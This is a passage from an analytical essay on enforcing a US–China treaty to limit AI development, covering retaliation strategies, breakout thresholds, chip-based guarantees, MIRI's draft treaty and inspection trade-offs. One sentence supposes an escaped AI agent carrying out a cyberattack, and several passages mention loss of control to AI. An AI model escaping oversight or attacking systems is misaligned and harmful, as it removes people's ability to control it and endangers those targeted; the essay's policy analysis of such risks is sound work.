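Schelling points out that someone facing a single large threat can also cheat in small steps, none dramatic enough to trigger it. The United States probably wouldn't restart the whole race if a Chinese laboratory exceeded a limit by 2%, and it might not at 4% either. Schelling's answer is to divide the threat into small steps as well. Someone who wants to stop a man kicking a dog should threaten a modest punishment for each step he takes towards it, even though his being closer does the dog no harm. For AI, each state could respond to a small violation by raising its own limit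 slightly. Both would need to agree on an arbitrary line in advance, perhaps an amount of computing power, since that is easier to measure than how dangerous a system is.

### A lead that builds slowly

Katzke and Futerman point out that gradual AI progress would give a rival time to respond before the leading state's advantage became decisive. *Against racing to AGI* questions whether the winner would necessarily gain a decisive advantage.

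The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 shows retaliation working in a contest of this kind. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing late that year without a treaty. The Soviet Union resumed on 1 September 1961, after preparing in secret, and the United States followed two weeks later. The Soviet Union gained something from its head start, but two weeks of testing could not have won it the Cold War. In 1963 the three countries signed a treaty that banned all but underground tests.

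This is a good reply to the claim that retaliation can never work in an AI race. But it doesn't cover a sudden leap, which is when a treaty would matter most. Governments would also have to believe in advance that progress would be slow, and a government that expected a leap might cheat even if no leap came.

The victim must also be able to restart its own programme quickly. If it takes a year to notice cheating and another year to rebuild the data centres it closed under the treaty, even a perfectly patient rival will cheat when its monthly chance of winning during those 24 months is above about 2.8%. Deep cuts therefore weaken the threat of retaliation that is meant to enforce them. Storing the chips under guard instead of destroying them would speed up retaliation, but also breakout. The kind of sabotage Hendrycks and colleagues propose would not require the victim to catch up, though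 it has other problems.

### Punishment through trade and by other countries

The victim can also retaliate outside the race. Schelling describes two games in which neither player has a useful threat if they treat the games separately. If they play both at once, one can threaten to do damage in the second game unless the other gives way in the first. Axelrod and Keohane likewise argue that whether reciprocity works depends partly on how states link issues.

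Suppose a state that cheated on an AI treaty also lost 2 a month in trade. Its payoff after retaliation would fall from 2 to 0, and the smallest δ that keeps the treaty would fall from one half to one quarter. A perfectly patient state would then need a 75% chance of winning before it cheated, instead of 50%. The lost trade still would not deter a state that was sure of winning.

Cutting off trade is also a less believable threat than racing. Once its rival is racing, a state wants to race anyway, but it may not want to lose its own exports. Linking trade to AI can also put the AI agreement at risk in a trade dispute. Scott Bessent and He Lifeng, who led the first session of the AI dialogue, also led their countries' trade talks in 2025, so either government could easily threaten the AI agreement over soybeans, as well as threaten tariffs over AI. Schelling notes that a player who fears such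 extortion should keep the two negotiations separate, for instance by giving each to a different negotiator.

Other countries might also punish a country that cheats, but they would have to identify it, target it and accept losses of their own. Each would prefer to leave this to others. The most useful allies would be Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, and the Netherlands, home of the only company that makes the machines needed to print them. Both rely on American protection and already restrict what they sell to China. They are therefore unlikely to punish the United States, while China has already suffered much of the punishment they could threaten. Third parties might make a Chinese promise somewhat more credible without doing the same for an American one, which would give Beijing a reason to distrust the arrangement.

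### False alarms and forgiveness

Under a grim trigger, a single false alarm ends the treaty for good. If there is a 1% chance each month that one government wrongly concludes that the other has cheated, the treaty has only about a 30% chance of lasting ten years. The prospect of false alarms also makes cheating more tempting, because a state has less to gain from keeping a treaty that may collapse anyway.

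Axelrod ran a tournament in which computer programs played the repeated prisoner's dilemma against each other. The winner, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, was tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. The most successful programs didn't cheat first, retaliated when others cheated, and were willing to forgive.

But two tit-for-tat players cope badly with mistakes. Suppose the United States wrongly believes that China raced in March, so it races in April while China restrains. In May, China copies the American move and races, while the United States restrains again. The two then take turns racing, and each averages 2.5 a month instead of 3. Another mistake might end the cycle or make both race at once. In the long run, each player races half the time, however rare the mistakes are.

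A more generous strategy ignores some apparent violations. A state that races alone for a month gains 1. If its rival then races for a month while the state holds back, the state gets 1 instead of 3, a loss of 2. A patient state will therefore comply if its rival retaliates against just over half of all violations, so the rival can ignore nearly half of the apparent violations it detects. But this depends on quick detection. A state that has raced unnoticed for a year has gained 12, and it would take more than six months of such punishment to outweigh that gain.

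Axelrod later found that contrition can also help. A contrite player that has cheated by mistake accepts its punishment without hitting back. A government that discovered one of its companies had broken the limit could follow this strategy by admitting the violation, shutting the project down and letting the other side make up the lost ground. Contrition doesn't help if the alarm was false, because the accused government wouldn't think it had done anything wrong.

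People seem to adjust their strategies to the risk of error. *Strategy Choice in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2019) found that when participants could see each other's moves perfectly, most used one of three strategies: always racing, tit for tat or a grim trigger. *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, 2012) added random errors to the game. Where cooperation could be sustained, the successful strategies didn't retaliate after a single apparent betrayal, and many tried to restore cooperation after punishing one.

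Those participants could lose a round and recover. A government could probably also recover if it overlooked a training run slightly above the limit, or spent a few weeks investigating whether an escaped AI agent had carried out a cyberattack. But if it suspected that its rival was a month from superintelligence, waiting a month to make sure could leave it unable to respond, while responding at once could restart the race over a mistake.

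## Inspection, penalties and shared benefits

Better treaty terms could help a government decide how to respond to a suspected violation. If inspectors find secret projects early, and such projects need years to succeed, the government has time to spend a month checking. The terms also affect whether a state tries to cheat. Retaliation alone may come too late to deter cheating, so a treaty has to make it unlikely to succeed, penalize it heavily when it fails, or make it less attractive than the benefits honest members receive.

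### The breakout threshold

Breakout means leaving a treaty or secretly breaking it in order to win the race before the others can respond. Suppose that a state which tries this either wins or gets caught and stopped, and let p be its chance of winning. Cheating is then worth

p × (value of winning) + (1 − p) × (value if caught).

Keeping the treaty brings the treaty value for certain. Cheating therefore pays if

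p > (treaty value − value if caught) / (value of winning − value if caught).

Suppose the treaty is worth 3, winning is worth 10, and a state that gets caught ends up in an ordinary race worth 2. The state then gains by cheating only if its chance of going undetected is above 12.5%, the same threshold as for a perfectly patient state with these payoffs in the repeated game. If the state instead expects the race to end in war or loss of control, and values it at −10, the threshold rises to 65%. Nobody has to impose this penalty, because it comes from the danger of the race itself, but it deters only a government that believes in the danger.

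| | Treaty value | Value if caught | Value of winning | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 3 | 2 | 10 | 12.5% |
| Winning brings less | 3 | 2 | 6 | 25% |
| Members get more from the treaty | 5 | 2 | 10 | 37.5% |
| Getting caught is disastrous | 3 | −10 | 10 | 65% |

A state gains by cheating only if its chance of success, p, is above a threshold. Penalties raise that threshold by making it worse to be caught, and shared benefits raise it by making the treaty more valuable. A rival that can defend itself well also raises it, because winning is then less valuable. Inspection lowers p and leaves the threshold unchanged. If every secret project succeeded unless inspectors stopped it, they would have to stop at least seven in eight to deter a state with a threshold of 12.5%. With a threshold of 65%, stopping 35% would be enough.

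Limits on chips and chip factories also reduce p, because a state that cheats must first build up its computing power, which gives the others more time to stop it. If a secret project has a 5% chance of succeeding each month, the others must stop it within about two and a half months to keep p below a threshold of 12.5%, or within about 20 months if the threshold is 65%.

Harsh penalties don't remove the need for accurate inspection, because the risk of a false accusation can deter honest states from signing. Suppose a false accusation leaves a state that keeps the treaty with a payoff of −10. If the risk of this is above about 8%, the treaty is worth less to that state than the 2 it would get from ordinary mutual racing, so it has no reason to sign.

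### Guarantees built into chips

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of a series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, make a similar calculation for treaties that rely on the chips themselves. They propose putting a second processor next to each AI chip, inside a tamper-resistant casing. This processor could prove to outsiders what the chip had done, or restrict what it could do in future.

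States could use chips to enforce an agreement in two ways. Under a verification agreement, the chips would show whether each state was following the rules, and the other states would respond if it wasn't. Under a ruleset agreement, the chips would not run forbidden computations, and changing the rules would require cryptographic signatures from all or most members.

Rivals would first have to trust the device. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two blocs could each make a processor for the same device, which would lock if the processors disagreed. Inspectors could also examine a random sample of finished devices in great detail. If they examined one in 1,000, the sample would have about a 63% chance of including at least one of 1,000 compromised devices.

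In Aarne and Petrie's stability calculation, the treaty outcome is worth 1, and losing the race or a catastrophe is worth 0. They assume that winning is worth at most 1.5 and that an uncoordinated race carries at least a 10% risk of catastrophe. A state that cheats first can then expect at most 1.35 (1.5 × 0.9) times its chance of winning, so cheating makes sense only if that chance is above about 74%. The breakout formula gives the same threshold if winning is valued at 1.35 to account for the risk of catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie think fast detection would keep a cheat's chances well below that threshold.

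The result depends heavily on the assumption that winning is worth 1.5. That figure is a compromise between a state that values extra territory and resources in proportion to their size, for which winning might be worth 2 to 10, and a state that is nearly content with what it has. The threshold falls to 56% if winning is worth 2, and to 11% if it is worth 10. A president who says that whoever wins AI wins may well value winning at more than 1.5.

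They also count defeat as no better than catastrophe, but admit this is probably unrealistic, since states would likely rather be conquered by people than destroyed by AI. If defeat is worth 0.5 instead of 0, the threshold falls from 74% to 61%.

One mistake makes their case look weaker than it is. They write that cooperation is stable, however likely the cheating state is to win, once the risk of catastrophe exceeds 1 divided by the value of winning. If winning is worth 1.5, that threshold is 67%. But their inequality gives 1 minus that fraction, or 33%.

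A state that is well ahead may not want to join the treaty. With an 80% chance of winning, it would get 1.08 from racing and 1 from joining. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the trailing state could offer concessions to make up the difference, which is only 0.08 in this case.

They think verification agreements would probably be more stable than rulesets. If a state found a way round a ruleset, it could race while its rivals' chips still obeyed the rules. Under a verification agreement, its rivals could respond at once. But that would require everyone to keep chips ready for a race, so the race could be very fast if the agreement collapsed.

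### A draft treaty against superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation, has published one of the most detailed proposals for a treaty. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) starts from the view that building superhuman AI with present methods will most likely cause a catastrophe. The full text, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, has 15 articles. The treaty would ban superintelligence until the world could build it safely, which might take decades, but would let people keep using existing AI.

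The draft limits the number of arithmetic operations, called floating-point operations or FLOP, that can be used in training. It measures computing power against Nvidia's H100 AI chip.

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| New training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training, above 10²³ FLOP, of a model older than the treaty | Banned |
| Other training above 10²² FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it first |
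| Training below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Running a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s | Only in declared facilities that inspectors monitor |

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the last rule would affect few individuals, but the first rule would affect every leading AI company. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, three times the proposed limit. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a system can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it, so they limit computing power instead.

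Members would have 120 days to move all their larger clusters into declared facilities. Inspectors would then check how the owners used those clusters, and would track new chips from the factory to the data centre. Members generally could not sell AI chips to states outside the treaty, which would give those states a reason to join.

The draft also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, and work on better AI chips. It allows research on specific uses such as medical diagnosis. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, and members would protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, few enough that governments could keep track of many of them.

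#### Breach and withdrawal

The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, which would set policy and oversee a technical body of experts. A state that suspected another of cheating could ask for an explanation, which the other would have to give within five days. If that didn't settle the matter, the Council could order an inspection of the suspected site at 24 hours' notice.

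However, the Council could order an inspection only by consensus, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of its own sites. Each could also block a finding that it had broken the treaty. Inspections are harder to block under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which the draft partly relies. Any member can demand an inspection of another, and it goes ahead unless three-quarters of that convention's council vote to stop it. But no member demanded one in the convention's first 25 years.

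The draft would also let a member with credible evidence of a project to build superintelligence take "Protective Actions", starting with sanctions where time allowed and escalating to sabotage or, as a last resort, military strikes. The member wouldn't need the Council's permission first, and the others would promise not to retaliate against measured action. On paper, this lowers the value of cheating if caught. But a government whose data centres have just been bombed might not regard the attack as measured, whatever it had promised. The treaty's final penalty for the United States or China is therefore the threat of sabotage or war that already exists without a treaty, plus rules for when to use it.

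A member could withdraw on the same grounds as from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but would have to give 12 months' notice instead of three. During that year it would hand over its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment or permanently disable them, and it would remain open to Protective Actions afterwards, so it could not use lawful withdrawal to get a head start. But a state leaving because it wants to race has little reason to help others disable its chips.

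#### Objections to the draft

Some critics will think the draft is too strict, and others that it leaves too much computing power in place. A government that kept its chips might be able to break out of the treaty quickly. Scher and colleagues estimate that rebuilding might take a decade or more if states dismantled the chips and the factories that make them. They chose to let states keep the chips so that people could go on benefiting from existing AI. In the breakout formula, keeping the chips raises the treaty value, but it also raises p.

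The restrictions on research are perhaps the hardest part to accept. Scher and colleagues call them regrettable but necessary, because the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI capability has been falling by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would need only 10²² a little over four years from now. Inspectors would have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters, and eventually perhaps ordinary computers. A limit on chips alone would therefore become less effective over time, but limiting research requires governments to watch what scientists are working on.

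The treaty's surveillance could help an authoritarian government. Scher and colleagues reply that racing is worse in this respect, because it could leave between one and ten people in control of a superintelligence. Their reply is partly convincing, but they compare the treaty only with a race that somebody wins.

Scher and colleagues also concede that the United States would give up its technological lead. This makes the treaty less valuable to the leading state, and the draft offers it little in return except safety. An American government that doubted the danger would see mostly drawbacks. They accept that the political will for their agreement doesn't exist yet.

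### Inspection that reveals too much

Inspection can also make a treaty less attractive to honest states. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that a state faces a trade-off between transparency and security. To prove that it is complying, it has to reveal something about its military capabilities, which may help its rival attack or gain some other advantage. If inspection thorough enough to satisfy one side is too revealing for the other, they can't agree, even though both would prefer a world with fewer weapons.

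One of their cases is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, when United Nations inspectors searched the country for banned weapons. Saddam Hussein's government had reason to fear that the inspections would help its enemies. American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on his security services.

To see the trade-off, suppose that in the earlier example inspection cuts a cheat's chance of winning to 10% but exposes secrets, lowering each state's payoff by x. The treaty is now worth 3 − x. If the penalty for cheating is an ordinary race, worth 2, the threshold is (1 − x)/8. When x is more than 0.2, the threshold falls below 10% and cheating becomes worthwhile again. A much harsher penalty would solve that problem, but if x is more than 1, the treaty is worth less than mutual racing and neither state will sign it.

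In AI, the most useful evidence is often the most sensitive. Under MIRI's draft, anyone planning a training run above 10²² FLOP would have to show the technical body all the code and data. Many military and intelligence data centres would also be large enough to need monitoring. The draft tries to limit leaks by allowing less physical access to sensitive sites and forbidding inspectors to take data away, but Scher and colleagues still list leaks among the drawbacks of their plan. Inspectors would also learn how far each country had got, and Emery-Xu and colleagues show that such knowledge can make a race either calmer or more dangerous.

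Hardware-enabled guarantees could ease the trade-off, because a chip could prove that it had complied with a rule without revealing anything else about its computations. Aarne and Petrie mention this possibility only briefly, in connection with military AI. They consider checking that weapons are purely defensive one of their most speculative ideas.

#### Two treaties with Moscow

The states that negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention avoided the trade-off by leaving out inspection. The Soviet Union signed it in 1972, and it came into force in 1975. Members promised not to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but no inspectors checked compliance. A member could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

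The Soviet government secretly expanded its biological weapons programme at about the time it joined the Biological Weapons Convention, and the programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. President Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992 that the military had been responsible.

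Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the programme who moved to the United States that year, wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed the Americans when they said they had given up their own biological weapons. If the Soviet leaders thought the same, the lack of inspection did harm in two ways. It let the Soviet Union cheat, and it left the United States unable to prove that it wasn't cheating.

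In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, by contrast, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 of them, with inspectors from the other side watching. Each country could also station inspectors permanently outside one of the other's missile factories. These inspectors could weigh vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile, and X-ray some of them, but they had no right to enter the factory.

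This arrangement limited the trade-off because inspectors could learn most of what they needed from a missile's size. Inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile, which Russia denied, and in 2019 the United States withdrew. The treaty had removed a whole class of weapons for about two decades, and the violation that ended it seems to have come after inspections stopped.

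Inspection was not the only reason for the difference. Missiles are large and easy to count, while a laboratory that makes vaccines can look much like one that makes weapons. Mikhail Gorbachev also wanted the INF Treaty for political and economic reasons, and might have kept it even with fewer inspectors.

AI is like missiles in that a data centre with 100,000 advanced chips is hard to hide, and like germs in that it is hard to tell from outside what the chips are doing. According to MIRI's commentary, inspectors outside could learn something from a data centre's power use, heat and network traffic. But the method that worked at the factory gates would not be enough to make them reasonably sure that nobody was training a banned system. For that, they would probably need some combination of people inside, cameras and monitoring devices on the chips.

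### Sharing technology with states that hold back

A treaty can also reward restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a bargain in which a laggard stops trying to build a transformative AI, and the leader shares some of its other discoveries in return. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states that promise not to build nuclear weapons can get this help.

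In the model, each discovery brings some benefit and may move the leader or the laggard closer to the transformative system, though neither knows how many more discoveries it will take. Research also sometimes causes accidents that harm both. Under the bargain, only the leader does research. Each time it makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either breaks the bargain, they race.

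Paying the laggard to stay out of the race would not work. A laggard that took a single large payment could go on racing afterwards. If the payments were regular, the leader would stop making them once it was too far ahead for the laggard to catch up. The laggard can foresee this, so it refuses the deal. Sharing technology keeps the laggard close enough to threaten to start racing again, and that threat gives the leader a reason to keep sharing.

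Whether the laggard races depends partly on how far behind it is. If ordinary advances in AI bring little benefit, a laggard that is far enough behind will not race. If those advances bring more benefit and the prize for the transformative system is also large, the bargain may work only when the gap is neither too small nor too large. In one example, both sides accept the bargain when the leader is two discoveries ahead. If the lead is only one discovery, the laggard would rather try to overtake, and if it is three or more, the leader is confident enough to stop sharing. Stafford and Trager also find that such bargains can hold even when monitoring is imperfect.

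Under this bargain the leader still builds the transformative system, whereas the other treaties aim for mutual restraint. The model ends when the leader succeeds. A Chinese government would have to accept an American victory in return for a growing supply of older American technology, with no guarantee of what the United States would do afterwards. The commitment problem that can lead to preventive war would fully return. The bargain may suit a laggard that expects to lose anyway and survive, but not one that expects defeat to mean subjugation.

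Sharing benefits could still help a treaty under which neither side builds superintelligence. Members might share medical systems, safety methods or access to existing models. In the breakout example, benefits worth an extra 2 raised the threshold from 12.5% to 37.5%. But some shared technology would also help a state break out. Critics of the Non-Proliferation Treaty make the same complaint about civilian nuclear aid, although Stafford and Trager note that only nine of about 40 countries able to build nuclear weapons have done so.

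*Towards mutually assured cooperation*, a short forum post, goes further and proposes a single AI programme that many countries would run and oversee together. It asserts that the economic gains would be similar to those from going alone, with much less risk. If that were true, states would have little economic reason to break out. But a state that wanted to dominate the others would still have a reason to do so, and it might learn much of what it needed to know from the shared programme.

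### Verification in late 2026

By late 2026, the United States and China had not agreed on any limits on AI training for inspectors to verify. David Sacks had recently cited the difficulty of verification as a reason not to slow down. He was right that no tested system could give each country confidence in the other, but some parts of such a system were feasible.

Governments could probably find the largest data centres. MIRI's draft estimates that intelligence services can locate those with the computing power of as few as about 10,000 H100s, and that smaller ones are harder to find. Governments also have long experience of monitoring sensitive industrial sites. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals to monitor nuclear facilities.

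Checking what chips are doing is much harder. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) acknowledges that it is difficult to tell harmless AI work from dangerous work. In November 2025, Scher and his colleagues thought that on-chip devices able to withstand tampering by a capable state were probably another two to five years away. That would mean late 2027 at the earliest, and it would take more time to fit the devices to existing chips or make new ones. Until then, a treaty would have to rely on inspectors inside the data centres or on switching the chips off. Inspectors could report a violation quickly, but they are the option that a government worried about its secrets would least like to accept.

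The problem has probably become harder since MIRI published its draft. If the computing power needed for a given capability kept falling by a factor of three a year, the limit of 16 H100s would have to drop to about five by November 2026 to give the same protection. The draft also concentrates on training, partly because the systems of August 2025 did not seem capable enough for their use to speed up AI research much. Newer systems are considerably better at research, so inspectors might now have to monitor how companies use their models as well as how they train them.

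Scher and colleagues suggest building up to a treaty in stages. In the first, the United States and China would make limited declarations about their chips and begin research on verification. Neither step would require much trust or commit a government to slowing down.
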